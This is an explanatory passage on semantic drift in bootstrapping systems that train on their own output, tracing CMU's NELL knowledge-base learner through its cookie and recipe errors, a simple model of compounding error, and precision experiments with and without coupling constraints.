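# Semantic drift in systems that train on their own output, from NELL to language models

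## How a system comes to train on its own output

Machine-learning systems usually learn from examples that people have labelled, such as photographs tagged with the animal in them or sentences with the names of cities marked. Labelling is slow and expensive, while unlabelled text is nearly free. Self-training reduces the amount of labelling people need to do. A model learns from whatever labels exist, produces further labels, answers or text, and then trains on what it has produced. Researchers have used the method since the 1990s to sort words and web pages, and developers of large language models use it today. Its weakness is that some of what a model produces is wrong, and the next version learns from the errors along with the correct output.

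The Never-Ending Language Learner (NELL), a program built at Carnegie Mellon University, had this problem. *Never-Ending Learning* (Mitchell, Cohen and colleagues, 2018) reports that NELL had been reading the web around the clock since January 2010 and that anyone could follow its facts, mistakes included, on a website. NELL was built to fill a knowledge base, which *Machine Knowledge* (Weikum, Razniewski and colleagues, 2021) defines as a collection of machine-readable facts about the real world. A search engine uses a knowledge base when it answers "dylan protest songs" with a list of songs instead of ten links. People wrote the early knowledge bases by hand, which kept them small. NELL's builders wanted a program that would write one itself, starting from a dozen or so examples of each kind of fact.

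### The bootstrapping loop

NELL is based on a form of self-training called bootstrapping. A bootstrapping system trains a model on a few labelled examples, uses it to label new data, adds the most confident labels to the training set, and repeats. *Coupled Semi-Supervised Learning* (Carlson, 2010), a doctoral thesis from the NELL group, illustrates this with the category "city".

People give the program a very large collection of sentences and four starting examples, called seeds, which are the city names Chicago, Pittsburgh, Beijing and Rome. The program searches the sentences for the seeds and records the words around them. "Daley is mayor of Chicago" yields the pattern "mayor of X", where X stands for any noun phrase, and other sentences yield "city square of X". The program then finds every sentence that contains "mayor of" and collects the name that follows. Most of these names are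 cities that nobody had supplied. The program adds the best-supported names to its list, uses the longer list to find more patterns, and uses those patterns to find more cities. It repeats this cycle until someone stops it.

"Best-supported" needs a measure. Carlson's program ranks a candidate name by the number of accepted patterns it appears with. It ranks a pattern by this fraction:

score of a pattern = (its occurrences with names already on the list) ÷ (all its occurrences)

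If "mayor of X" occurs 1,000 times in the text, and X is a name already on the list in 700 of those places, the pattern scores 700/1,000, or 0.7. In each round the program promotes at most 100 names and 5 patterns per category, which means it adds them to the set it trains on next. The numerator is the weak point, because the program has no true list of the world's cities. It counts matches against its own list, including the names it added in earlier rounds.

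People who evaluate such a system from outside measure its precision, the share of accepted items that are correct, and its recall, the share of all correct items that the system accepted. If a system lists 100 names as cities and 90 of them are real cities, its precision is 90 per cent. If the text mentions 1,000 cities in all, its recall is 9 per cent. Looser patterns tend to raise recall and lower precision.

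The pattern "live in X" occurs often with all four seeds, so it looks like a good sign of a city, but people also live in Europe and in California. Once "California" is on the list of cities, patterns that suit American states score better in the next round and bring in more states. This is semantic drift, the gradual shift of a learned category away from its intended meaning as wrong labels enter the training set and lead to more wrong labels. Carlson attributes it to a task with too few constraints, which lets many wrong hypotheses fit the seeds. Chicago, Pittsburgh, Beijing and Rome are all cities, but they are also places where people live, and the system can't tell from the four names alone which category the human had in mind.

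### Where the method and the term came from

The loop is some fifteen years older than NELL. In 1995 Yarowsky, in *Unsupervised Word Sense Disambiguation Rivaling Supervised Methods*, used it to separate the two main senses of words like "plant". He first labelled 82 uses that appeared with the seed word "life" as living things and 106 that appeared with "manufacturing" as factories, which left 98 per cent of the 7,538 uses unlabelled. The program learned further clues from the labelled uses, such as "animal" or "equipment" nearby, labelled more uses with them, and repeated the process. Accuracy exceeded 96 per cent. Yarowsky described the procedure as self-correcting, with some justification, because he gave it a second source of evidence. A word nearly always keeps one sense within a document (99.8 per cent of the time in his check of ten words), so the program could use the majority sense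 in a document to correct a stray label.

Blum and Mitchell (1998), in *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training*, built a second source of evidence into the method. They split the information about a web page into two views, the words on the page and the words in the links pointing to it, and trained a separate classifier on each. The most confident labels from both then went into the next round of training. Tom Mitchell later taught a course at Carnegie Mellon called "Read the Web", and the NELL project grew out of it.

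The closest precedent for the city example is the program that Riloff and Jones described in *Learning Dictionaries for Information Extraction by Multi-Level Bootstrapping* (1999), which alternated between learning patterns and learning words. They ran it on company web pages and on news reports about terrorism, mostly from Latin America. When they set it to collect locations, the pattern "shot in X" extracted towns but also "head" and "back". They warned that "a few bad entries can quickly infect the dictionary". To counter this, they added an outer loop that kept only the five most reliable new words from each run before starting over.

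Like Carlson, McIntosh and Curran (2009), in *Reducing semantic drift with bagging and distributional similarity*, credit the problem's present name, "semantic drift", to a 2007 paper by Curran, Murphy and Scholz. McIntosh and Curran illustrate it with a list of women's first names that turns into a list of flowers after Iris and Rose are added. The 2007 paper also proposed countering drift by growing several categories at once and allowing no word in more than one. Murphy and Curran, in *Experiments in Mutual Exclusion Bootstrapping*, admitted that this assumption is far from realistic but reported that it works well. NELL used the idea on a much larger scale.

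### NELL as its builders first described it

In *Toward an Architecture for Never-Ending Language Learning*, Carlson, Betteridge and colleagues (2010) gave NELL two daily tasks: to extract more facts from the web, and to learn to extract them better than the day before. They hypothesized that repetition on the web would make this possible. Many facts appear there repeatedly in different words, so a system that misses a fact in one sentence may find it in another.

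The team first had to specify what kinds of fact to look for, and supplied 123 categories, such as city, bird and sports team, and 55 relations, such as which team plays which sport. Categories and relations are both predicates, and the full set of predicates with the rules that connect them is the ontology. Each predicate came with 10 to 15 seeds. Each category also had five starter patterns, and each relation had five false examples, most of which the team made by shuffling the members of true pairs. The system had to find everything else in a collection of 500 million English web pages (2 billion sentences) and through live web searches.

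Four extraction modules each used a different kind of evidence. A text-pattern learner ran the loop described above on the 2 billion sentences. A list learner searched the web for small sets of accepted names, fetched the resulting pages and looked for lists and tables that contained both those names and new ones. If three known car makers appear in the same column of a table, the other names in that column are probably car makers too.

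The third module, a word-shape classifier, used only the name. A phrase whose last word is "peak" is probably a mountain, and one that ends in "college" is probably a university. The module classified only candidates that other modules had proposed, and only in categories with at least 100 accepted members to learn from. The rule learner used only the knowledge base, inferring new facts from regularities among accepted ones. One of its rules, with a probability of 0.95, was that an athlete in the NBA plays basketball. It ran once every ten rounds, and a person spent a few minutes approving or rejecting its rules.

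The modules proposed candidate facts, and a separate component, the Knowledge Integrator, decided which to promote. The team called the promoted facts "beliefs", meaning only that they were accepted entries in a database. The decision depended on the probability attached to each candidate. For the text-pattern learner, this was 1 − 0.5^c, where c is the number of accepted patterns that had found the candidate. One pattern gives 0.5, two give 0.75 and four give just under 0.94. The list learner used the same formula but counted page templates instead of patterns. The formula would follow if each pattern were wrong half the time, independently of the others, but Carlson and colleagues present it only as a heuristic.

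The Integrator then promoted candidates to which a single module gave a probability above 0.9. For the text-pattern learner, that required at least four separate patterns. The Integrator also promoted candidates that more than one module had proposed, even weakly. A name with 0.75 from the text patterns and 0.5 from a web list therefore qualified, although neither score was enough alone. More than half of all promotions were based on several sources. The Integrator rejected candidates that broke a coupling constraint, a rule that the outputs of two or more learned functions must satisfy together, such as "nothing is both a city and an emotion".

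At the end of each round, every module retrained on the enlarged set of beliefs, except the rule learner, which retrained less often. In 67 days, NELL completed 66 rounds and promoted 242,453 beliefs. The team estimated that about 74 per cent of them were correct.

Carlson and colleagues compare this cycle to expectation-maximisation, a standard method for fitting a model when part of the data is missing. The current model guesses the missing values, and then a new model is fitted to the data with those guesses filled in. Better models give better guesses, and the two steps repeat until little changes. In NELL's case, the missing values are the answers to a huge number of yes-or-no questions, such as whether "Fording River" is a river. The modules and the Integrator estimate the answers, and then the modules retrain as though the estimates were known answers.

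The team calls NELL an approximation to expectation-maximisation, and it differs most from that method in how it handles errors. Standard expectation-maximisation keeps each guess as a probability and recalculates all of them in every round, so a bad early guess can fade as the model improves. In 2010, NELL made yes-or-no decisions and never demoted a belief it had promoted. Later, when the knowledge base had grown to about 120 million beliefs, each with a confidence attached, Mitchell and colleagues listed removing old incorrect beliefs among the program's daily tasks. Even standard expectation-maximisation would have given only partial protection. It guarantees that the model's fit to the data never gets worse from one round to the next, but a category can fit the data very well after it has stopped meaning what the people who defined it intended.

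### Two ways a language model trains on its own output

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Developers train it on enormous amounts of text, much of it from the web, by adjusting the network's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. To write, the program draws a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The model has no ontology or list of beliefs. Its information about cities, for example, is spread over billions of numbers, so a developer who finds a false statement in its output cannot correct it by deleting an entry, as NELL's maintainers could.

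Language models train on their own output in two ways, which carry different risks. The first is training on free text that a model has generated. This happens by accident when people post model-written pages on the web and a developer collects them to train the next model, and on purpose when a developer generates articles or exercises as training material. The text can be used without anyone having accepted any particular sentence as true. Much of the research on this route concerns model collapse, the loss of quality or diversity over generations of models. The second is training on answers that the system has accepted as correct. The model answers a question, often many times, and a verifier accepts some of the answers and rejects the rest. The verifier may be a proof checker, a unit test (a small program that checks whether other code works), a person, another model or the same model.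 The accepted answers become pseudo-labels, which training treats as true. This is very close to NELL's promotion step. When the model is its own verifier, the problem with the city list returns, because the system judges new material by what it has already learned.

NELL's builders relied on coupling constraints from the start and later added short human reviews every few weeks. Can constraints and scheduled human correction keep a system that trains on its own output from compounding its errors, and do they still work when that system is a language model?

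## How one wrong label becomes many

### The cookie error

NELL's best-known mistake began with a correct entry, "cookies", in its list of baked goods. But "cookies" also means the small files that websites store in a visitor's browser, and many sentences on the web are about whether cookies "are enabled in" a particular browser. Carlson and colleagues report that the text-pattern learner adopted "X are enabled in" as a sign of a baked good. The pattern then produced a new candidate, "persistent cookies", which are browser files that stay on a computer after the browser closes.

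One pattern alone was not enough for promotion, but the word-shape classifier gave "persistent cookies" a high probability because it had learned from the existing baked goods that a phrase ending in "cookies" probably belongs with them. The Integrator then promoted the phrase. The agreement was weak evidence, because both modules had relied on the same ambiguous word. NELL stored names as strings of letters, with no record of which thing a string referred to, so it could not distinguish one kind of cookie from the other.

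The errors that followed the first wrong label did more damage than the label itself. According to press reports in October 2010, the first wrong entry was "Internet cookies", which NELL had found in the sentence "I deleted my Internet cookies". When NELL then processed "I deleted my files", it classified files as baked goods too. Carnegie Mellon University's *NELL*, a profile of the project, describes a "domino effect" of mistakes in the category. Dennis Baron, writing on the blog of Oxford University Press (2010), found both persistent cookies and internet cookies listed as baked goods. Carlson dates the change to round 23, when NELL promoted "cookie information", "encryption technology" and "tracking cookies", and many other technology terms followed. The accounts differ on which phrase came first but agree on how the error spread. Unlike "persistent cookies", "files" does not contain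 the name of a baked good, and it entered the category only because another wrong entry was already there. The errors kept accumulating until the team intervened manually.

The same thing happened in other categories. NELL promoted "nut recipes" and "fruit recipes" as fruits in round 6. The word-shape classifier then learned that the names of fruits end in "recipes", and NELL went on to promote "strawberry recipes" and "avocado recipes". In the category for awards and tournaments, NELL promoted the score "3-2" in round 10, and later "7-1", "6-5" and many similar strings. Some runs of errors came from a bad rule alone, with no earlier error behind it. For example, the classifier learned from correct beliefs that the names of insects and their relatives end in "beetles", and it accepted "research on beetles".

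Carlson's thesis also gives a rough idea of what share of NELL's errors came after a category had drifted. After 100 rounds, a collaborator reviewed NELL's promotions and could either mark single entries as wrong or declare a predicate untrustworthy from a certain point on and discard everything promoted to it since. Out of 320,892 category entries, the collaborator marked 5,762 individually and discarded 76,146 in bulk, so about 93 per cent of the rejected entries came from categories that had already drifted. The true share of errors is probably lower, because the bulk method must have discarded some correct entries as well, but the imbalance is very large. Relations did much better, and the collaborator discarded only 456 of their 24,132 entries in bulk.

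### Drift from correct seeds

The list of cities that came to include California drifted even though all four of its seeds were correct. Carlson ran a similar test on real data with the category "country". He gave a program with no coupling constraints 15 seeds, from Austria to the United States. Of the patterns that occurred with at least two seeds, the program kept the five whose occurrences most often involved a seed: "war with X", "war in X", "invasion of X", "occupation of X" and "ambassador to X".

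All five are phrases people write about countries, and four of them are about war. The program used these patterns to collect planet Earth, North Africa and Freetown, the capital of Sierra Leone, as countries. Planet Earth appeared with "invasion of", "occupation of" and "war with". Freetown matched four of the five patterns, which would have been enough for promotion in NELL without other evidence. Counting patterns gives little protection here because the patterns overlap heavily in meaning. An army that invades a place often then occupies it, so a wrong name that matches one of these patterns is likely to match the others.

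A wrong label leads to more errors in the next round. *Never Ending Language Learning* (Mitchell, 2014) illustrates this with a list of cities that starts with Paris, Pittsburgh, Seattle and Montpelier. The pattern "live in X" adds San Francisco and Berlin, but also "denial", from the phrase "live in denial". With "denial" on the list, "traits such as X" looks like a good pattern for cities, and it adds "anxiety" and "selfishness". The list starts to drift toward personality traits within two steps, even though the program follows its rules correctly in both.

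### A small model of compounding

These examples contain two kinds of error, and a simple model shows why the difference matters. The model is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Let e be the share of wrong labels in the training set. After the next round of labelling and retraining, the share is:

next e = a + b × e

The number a is the error rate the system would have even after training on perfect labels. "Persistent cookies" counts toward a because it came from a correct belief. The number b measures how strongly existing errors produce new ones, as "Internet cookies" produced "files". If b is 0.5, a training set with 10 per cent errors adds 5 percentage points of error to the next round, on top of a.

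When b is below 1, the error share rises until another round leaves it unchanged. At that point e = a + b × e, so e = a/(1 − b). In the table, the initial training set has no errors and a is 0.05.

| Error share | b = 0.5 | b = 0.9 | b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 round | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| After 5 rounds | 9.7% | 20.5% | 25% |
| After 10 rounds | 10.0% | 32.6% | 50% |
| After 20 rounds | 10.0% | 43.9% | 100% |
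| In the long run | 10% | 50% | 100% |

The three systems make the same number of new errors and look the same after one round. They diverge later because their errors lead to different numbers of further errors. Each new error leads on average to b more in the next round, b² in the round after that, and so on. If b is below 1, the total including the original is 1/(1 − b), which is two errors when b is 0.5 and ten when b is 0.9. If b is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and the share of wrong labels grows until every label is wrong, which takes nine rounds at b = 1.2.

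The formula also suggests that a lasting remedy has to lower a or b. Coupling constraints, such as mutual exclusion and type checks, can lower both. Deleting wrong entries by hand lowers e, but if a and b stay the same, e climbs back towards its previous level.

NELL kept its old beliefs, so the correct early ones diluted the later errors and slowed the process. In real systems, b also varies widely between errors. A wrong entry that appears in thousands of sentences can support many new patterns, while a rare one may support none.

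### Why the seeds lose their influence

The model describes how much error builds up, but not what a category drifts toward. Komachi, Kudo and colleagues (2008) studied that question in *Graph-based Analysis of Semantic Drift in Espresso-like Bootstrapping Algorithms*. Espresso is a bootstrapping program that scores every pattern and name. A pattern scores well if it occurs with high-scoring names, and vice versa, so the program repeatedly computes each set of scores from the other.

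This invented example has three names and three patterns. A 1 means that the name and the pattern occur together in the text.

| Pattern | Chicago | California | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| "mayor of X" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "live in X" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "travel across X" | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The category is "city" and the only seed is Chicago, which appears with the patterns "mayor of" and "live in". California and Europe appear with "live in" and "travel across". Chicago starts with a score of 1 and the other two names with 0. In each round, a pattern's score is the sum of its names' scores, and a name's new score is the sum of its patterns' scores. In the first round, "mayor of" and "live in" score 1 and "travel across" scores 0, so Chicago leads with 2, and California and Europe get 1 each. In the second round, the patterns score 2, 4 and 2, and all three names get 6. In the third round, the patterns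 score 6, 18 and 12, so California and Europe get 30 each, and Chicago, the only city of the three, ranks last with 24.

Further rounds change the ranking very little. Chicago's score settles at about 0.73 times that of the other two. Starting from Europe instead of Chicago leads to the same proportions, so the choice of seed makes no difference in the long run.

The reason lies in the mathematics of repeated multiplication. If M is the table above, written as a matrix, one full round multiplies the list of name scores by the matrix MᵀM, where Mᵀ is M with its rows and columns exchanged:

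| MᵀM | Chicago | California | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| California | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Europe | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Every matrix of this kind has certain lists of numbers, called eigenvectors, that it scales without changing their proportions. Each eigenvector's scaling factor is its eigenvalue, and here the eigenvalues are about 4.73, 1.27 and 0. Any starting list of scores is a mixture of the eigenvectors, and each round multiplies each part of the mixture by its own eigenvalue. The part with the largest eigenvalue soon far outgrows the rest. This procedure, called power iteration, is used to find the dominant eigenvector, the one with the largest eigenvalue. In the example, what remains of the seed shrinks each round to about 27 per cent of its previous relative size (1.27 ÷ 4.73).

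Komachi and colleagues showed that a simplified version of Espresso also drifts, provided that the names and patterns form one connected graph. The final ranking depends on which names and patterns have the densest connections in the text, and the seeds only set the starting point. They pointed out that a well-known method for ranking web pages drifts off topic for the same reason. To reduce the drift, they proposed scoring methods that give less weight to long chains of connections, so that names close to the seeds still rank higher.

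This makes Carlson's remark that the task has too few constraints more precise. Repeated scoring favours whatever the text connects most densely, so drift can happen without an unlucky seed or an odd sentence. This would also fit the way NELL's categories for baked goods and card games moved towards the web's huge amount of repetitive writing about browsers and online casinos.

However, that result describes the long-run behavior of a simplified program. A real program keeps only its best few candidates in each round and stops after a limited number of rounds, so its early choices can have lasting effects. McIntosh and Curran measured these effects in two bootstrapping programs, Basilisk and their own WMEB, which collected medical terms in ten categories, such as cells, diseases and drugs, from 16 million research abstracts. They ran both programs with ten sets of seeds, drawn at random from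 terms already known to be correct, with five seeds for each category.

Depending on the seeds, Basilisk's average precision over the first 100 terms in each category ranged from 58 to 79 per cent, and WMEB's from 79 to 94 per cent. Seeds that worked well for one program did not reliably work well for the other. Seeds hand-picked by experts did much better than the average for random seeds with Basilisk, but only about as well with WMEB. Two runs of Basilisk from different seeds shared, on average, only 18 per cent of their first 100 terms and 39 per cent of their first 500. The rise is consistent with the seeds gradually losing their influence, though lists of a limited category also tend to overlap more as they get longer.

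A good result from one set of seeds is therefore weak evidence that a bootstrapping system works well. NELL's builders published one long run, which used one set of seeds.

### NELL's first 67 days

Carlson and colleagues checked whether quality changed over the 66 rounds of that run by dividing the run into three equal parts and drawing 100 random beliefs from those NELL promoted in each. Several people judged whether each belief was correct and discussed their disagreements. They counted a fact that had once been true, such as the name of a team's former coach, as correct.

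| Rounds | Promotions | Estimated precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1–22 | 88,502 | 90% |
| 23–44 | 77,835 | 71% |
| 45–66 | 76,116 | 57% |

The overall figure of 74 per cent is the average of these three, weighted by number of promotions. NELL promoted only 14 per cent fewer beliefs in the last third than in the first, but on these estimates the number of correct ones fell from about 80,000 to 43,000, and the number of wrong ones rose from about 9,000 to 33,000. With samples of 100, the margin of error is up to 10 percentage points either way, far too small to explain a fall from 90 to 57 per cent.

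Carlson and colleagues also chose 14 predicates at random from those with at least ten promotions, and judged up to 25 beliefs per predicate in each third of the run. The table shows seven of the 14.

| Predicate | Precision, rounds 1–22 | Rounds 23–44 | Rounds 45–66 | Promotions, first third | Promotions, last third |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| recordLabel | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1,384 | 748 |
| vertebrate | 100% | 100% | 96% | 1,196 | 714 |
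| city | 92% | 80% | 96% | 4,311 | 1,002 |
| magazine | 96% | 68% | 80% | 1,235 | 664 |
| teamWonTrophy | 88% | 72% | 44% | 119 | 174 |
| productType | 28% | 44% | 20% | 35 | 195 |
| cardGame | 40% | 20% | 0% | 584 | 2,472 |

NELL's overall precision fell steadily, but the precision of most of these predicates did not. Precision for record labels stayed at 100 per cent throughout, and precision for cities dipped and recovered. Precision for card games was poor from the start and got worse, until none of the 25 sampled entries was a card game. Carlson and colleagues attribute this to the amount of casino spam on the web, which led NELL to promote strings like "deposit casino bonuses free online list". According to the thesis, the category first took in other games, such as "american roulette" and "slot machines", and later filled with noise.

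Overall precision depends on how many entries each predicate promoted as well as how accurate they were. The accurate categories in the table slowed down, while the three least accurate predicates sped up. The category for card games produced more than four times as many entries in the last third as in the first. Weighted by promotions, the combined precision of the 14 predicates falls from 92 to 59 per cent, close to the result for NELL as a whole. Without card games, it falls only from 95 to 89 per cent, so most of the decline in this small group came from one inaccurate, fast-growing category. The collaborator's bulk discards after 100 rounds suggest that something similar happened across the whole system.

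### Harder facts or inherited mistakes

Carlson and colleagues give two reasons for the decline. NELL extracted the easiest facts first, so later rounds needed more accurate extractors to keep the same precision. NELL also made mistakes that led it to learn to make more mistakes, and only this second problem is drift. If running out of easy facts were the only problem, a better rule for when to stop would be enough, and the training set would not be a concern.

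The 2010 figures can't show how much each cause contributed, because by round 50 the remaining facts were harder and the training set was also dirtier. The earlier model can fit the figures either way if each third of the run counts as one round. If earlier errors have no effect (b = 0) and a rises from 0.10 to 0.29 and then 0.43 as the facts get harder, the model reproduces NELL's estimated error shares exactly. If the facts never get harder (a stays at 0.10) and b is 1.5, the error shares are 10, 25 and 47.5 per cent, all within five points of the estimates and well inside their margin of error.

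The individual predicates don't settle the question either. The world has a great many record labels and comparatively few card games. Once a program has found most of the real members of a small category, nearly everything it adds will be wrong, even if its earlier entries were correct. The perfect score for record labels may therefore reflect the size of the category, and it doesn't rule out the possibility that facts in general got harder. The histories of "cookies" and "recipes" do show mistakes leading to further mistakes, but they are selected cases and don't measure how common the process was.

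The team could have separated the causes by copying NELL at round 44, removing the false beliefs from one copy, and letting both copies run on. Facts would be about equally hard for both, so a difference in precision would show the effect of the inherited errors. NELL also kept a record of the evidence for each belief, which the judges could have used to trace wrong beliefs back to earlier wrong ones. Carlson and colleagues report neither kind of test.

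McIntosh and Curran came close to such an experiment with their medical terms. WMEB drifted even though it made its categories compete for terms. With hand-picked seeds, its precision fell from 90.3 per cent for the first 200 terms in each category to 82.3 per cent for terms 401 to 600, and then to 62.0 per cent for terms 801 to 1,000. The decline looks much like NELL's and has the same two possible explanations.

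They then added a test for drift. For each candidate term, the program compared the words that typically appeared around it with those around the earliest terms on the list and those around the latest additions. It divided the candidate's similarity to the earliest terms by its similarity to the latest additions, and rejected candidates that scored below 0.2. A low score meant that the candidate resembled the latest additions much more than the earliest terms.

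When McIntosh and Curran used this test to clean up the list after the program had finished, precision for terms 801 to 1,000 hardly changed, at 62.1 per cent. When they used it during learning, so that rejected terms never entered the training set, precision in that range rose to 79.3 per cent. Precision improved most in two of the categories that had drifted furthest, rising from 41.5 to 87.5 per cent for antibodies and from 33 to 92 per cent for mutations.

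The test was the same both times, but it acted at a different point. Keeping the terms that failed it out of the training set recovered 17 of the 28 points of precision that WMEB had lost between the first 200 terms and the last 200. That was the best of four settings, and the weakest recovered 10 points. McIntosh and Curran also chose the threshold of 0.2 by trial, which may make the result look better than it is. Even so, a substantial part of the late decline in this system came from errors that the program had learned from, since the change should have brought little extra benefit if late terms had been wrong merely because they were hard. With the best setting, precision still fell from 90.5 to 79.3 per cent over the run, either because the later terms were harder or because some drift got past the test.

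## Mutual exclusion and type checks in NELL

NELL's builders also wanted to keep wrong entries out of the training set, but they used a different test from the one for medical terms. They gave NELL rules about how its categories and relations fit together, and NELL could not train on a candidate that broke a rule.

Mutual exclusion rules take little human effort to write. The seeds for "city" are all positive examples, so they don't show where the category ends. If a person states once that nothing is both a city and an emotion, every emotion NELL has learned becomes a negative example for "city". NELL then gains more negative examples as it learns, without further labelling.

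### The rules in symbols

In the table, City(x) means x is a city, → means "implies", ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". The first three examples follow Mitchell and colleagues, and the fourth is a rule NELL learned.

| Constraint | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual exclusion | Beverage(x) → ¬Emotion(x) | No beverage is an emotion |
| Subset | Beverage(x) → Food(x) | Every beverage is a food |
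| Type check | zooInCity(x, y) → Zoo(x) ∧ City(y) | If x is a zoo in the city y, then x is a zoo and y is a city |
| Learned rule | athletePlaysForTeam(x, z) ∧ teamPlaysInLeague(z, y) → athleteInLeague(x, y) | An athlete whose team plays in a league plays in that league |

People wrote the first three kinds into the ontology. They did not have to list every pair of exclusive categories, because a category normally inherits the exclusions of the broader category above it. The fourth kind is a Horn clause, an if-then rule with a single conclusion. NELL's rule learner found this one and gave it a probability of 0.90. A learned rule adds new beliefs and also links three relations, since NELL's answers for them should agree with the rule. A learned rule can also be false. According to Carlson, the rule learner once produced a rule that every team that plays football belongs to the NFL.

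By 2018, NELL had more than 4,100 functions to learn and over a million constraints between them. Some required agreement between classifiers that used different evidence. Mitchell and colleagues write all the constraints as strict logic, but NELL mostly treated them as soft, so it could break one and incur a penalty.

### The Coupled Pattern Learner

NELL's text-pattern learner, the Coupled Pattern Learner, follows the loop from the city example and adds a filter. In each round, it runs four steps for every predicate: extract, filter, rank and promote.

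It first uses the patterns it promoted in the previous round to extract new names, and keeps the 1,000 that occur with the most patterns. It then applies the constraints. Let n be the number of times a candidate occurs with the category's own promoted patterns, and m the number of times it occurs with the patterns of exclusive categories. The program rejects the candidate unless

n ≥ 3 × m

The counts below are invented, for the category "city".

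| Candidate | With city patterns (n) | With patterns of exclusive categories (m) | n ÷ m | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lisbon | 900 | 60 | 15 | Kept |
| denial | 200 | 500 | 0.4 | Rejected |
| Florence | 600 | 300 | 2 | Rejected |

"Denial" gets its 200 matches with city patterns from phrases such as "live in denial", but it matches emotion patterns more often and would need 1,500 city matches to pass. Lisbon passes despite 60 stray matches, though a strict ban on overlap would have rejected it. Florence is a real city, but the filter rejects it because it is also a woman's name. A candidate with no matches in exclusive categories passes automatically, even if it is wrong, and this caused many of NELL's later failures.

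The program applies the same test to patterns, with the roles of pattern and instance reversed. If "live in X" occurs 700 times with known cities and 400 times with known states and countries, the ratio is 1.75, which is too low, so the program drops the pattern. For relations, the program also counts matches with the false examples people supplied at the start.

Carlson set the ratio at three for these experiments and raised it to ten for the larger system that became NELL. He did not test other values in either case, so nobody knows how much the results depend on the ratio.

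The program then ranks the surviving names and patterns as in the city example. A bad pattern can still score well by matching bad names, so the filter has to remove the errors that ranking misses.

Finally, the program promotes the best-ranked names and patterns. To be promoted, a name must occur with at least two promoted patterns, and a pattern with at least two promoted names. A pair of names for a relation must also pass a type check. Each name in the pair must occur with at least one pattern for its required category and must not already belong to a category that is mutually exclusive with it. This is a weak test because a single pattern is enough.

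Carlson's seeds for "country" produced mostly patterns about war without the filter. With it, they produced "nations like X", "countries other than X", "country like X", "nations such as X" and "countries, like X". All five patterns name the category, so they are much less likely to pick up continents and planets.

### Ten rounds with and without coupling

To measure the effect of the constraints, Carlson ran the program for ten rounds with them and ten without. Both versions started from the same seeds, read the same 514 million sentences, and learned 44 categories and 27 relations, mostly about companies and sport. He ran the same comparison on the list learner, whose coupled version discards any page that yields a member of an exclusive category. For example, a page listing members of the US House of Representatives by state yields all 50 states but also Guam and Puerto Rico. If Guam is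 already recorded in a category that excludes states, the program discards the page as too broad.

Carlson drew 30 promoted items at random for each predicate and version, and paid three people on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to judge whether each item was correct, with the majority deciding. He checked 100 of the verdicts himself and agreed with 96. In three of the four he disagreed with, the workers had rejected a correct item, so the precision figures may be slightly too low.

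| What the program learned | Average precision, coupled | Average precision, uncoupled | Promotions per predicate, coupled | Promotions per predicate, uncoupled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Categories from text patterns | 78% | 41% | 360 | 960 |
| Categories from web lists | 78% | 59% | 271 | 976 |
| Relations from text patterns | 89% | 69% | 95 | 463 |
| Relations from web lists | 91% | 91% | 23 | 149 |

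A sample of 30 gives only a rough estimate of precision for a single predicate, but the pattern across predicates is clear. With text patterns, the coupled version was more precise on 55 predicates and less precise on 12.

The constraints also kept the program from promoting many correct items. Counting them requires giving larger categories more weight, which changes the precision for categories learned from text to 79 per cent with coupling and 42 per cent without it. On that basis, the coupled version promoted about 284 correct names and 76 wrong ones per category, while the uncoupled version promoted about 403 correct names and 557 wrong ones. By the same calculation, coupling reduced the number of correct names learned from web lists from about 576 to 233 per category, and the number of correct pairs learned from text from about 282 to 86 per relation.

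A bootstrapping program uses the items it promotes as its next training set, so a list in which one name in five is wrong is a much better starting point than one in which most are wrong. Someone who only wanted a long list to check by hand might still prefer the uncoupled version.

The difference in precision is partly because the uncoupled version promoted far more names, and names promoted later tend to be wrong more often. Carlson therefore compared lists of equal length, cutting the longer list for each predicate to match the shorter one. For categories learned from text, the coupled version still led by 78 to 62 per cent, so 16 of the original 37 points remained. For relations, it led by 89 to 79 per cent.

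For web lists, coupling had almost no advantage, with the coupled version at 78 per cent for categories and the uncoupled version at 76. The coupled version was better on 22 predicates and worse on 18, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.636; a conference paper on the same experiment gives 0.458, which is also not significant). Coupling helped the list learner mainly by making it promote fewer names.

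Promoting fewer names is useful in itself when a category is small. The coupled text learner promoted 11 sports leagues, all judged correct in the sample, while the uncoupled one promoted 901, of which about 7 per cent were correct. For reptiles, the coupled learner promoted 19 names at 95 per cent precision, against 912 at 3 per cent for the uncoupled one. Once the real members run out, nearly every remaining candidate belongs to another category, and the filter rejects it if NELL includes that category. The constraints made no clear difference for universities, which are far more numerous (precision was 93 per cent with the constraints and 97 per cent without).

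The experiment's results are limited to ten rounds on an ontology that Carlson designed with coupling in mind. He had added some categories specifically to supply negative examples, such as actors, politicians and scientists to keep errors out of the list of athletes. NELL used the same kinds of constraint throughout its first 66 rounds, with the stricter ratio of ten, and its estimated precision still fell sharply. Jiang, Lowd and Dou concluded in *Learning to Refine an Automatically Extracted Knowledge Base using Markov Logic* that coupling slows the decline without entirely preventing it.

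### Categories without the right neighbours

The constraints only partly protected the category "country". Its first patterns were good, yet after ten rounds the coupled text learner had promoted 1,000 countries, the most it could, with a precision of 57 per cent. Even that figure may be too high, since it implies about 570 correct names for a world with roughly 200 countries. The judges may have accepted many alternative names or been lenient. The ontology had categories for cities and for states or provinces, but none for continents or regions, so a name like North Africa had no category of its own that could have excluded it from "country". The list learner did much better with the same constraints, promoting 130 countries at 97 per cent precision.

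The text learner was also imprecise on common nouns, with precision of 20 per cent for sports equipment, 40 per cent for tools and 53 per cent for character traits. Carlson expected a fuller hierarchy of common nouns to help, because these categories had few close neighbours. Bad entries in one category then weakened the type checks that depended on it. The relation between sports and their equipment reached only 33 per cent, though this was better than the 3 per cent it reached without any check. One of its entries gives "player" as equipment for soccer.

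A type check can also be too broad. Carlson gives this as a likely reason for NELL's poor results on the relation between products and their types. The ontology only required the second name to be an "item", which excludes very little.

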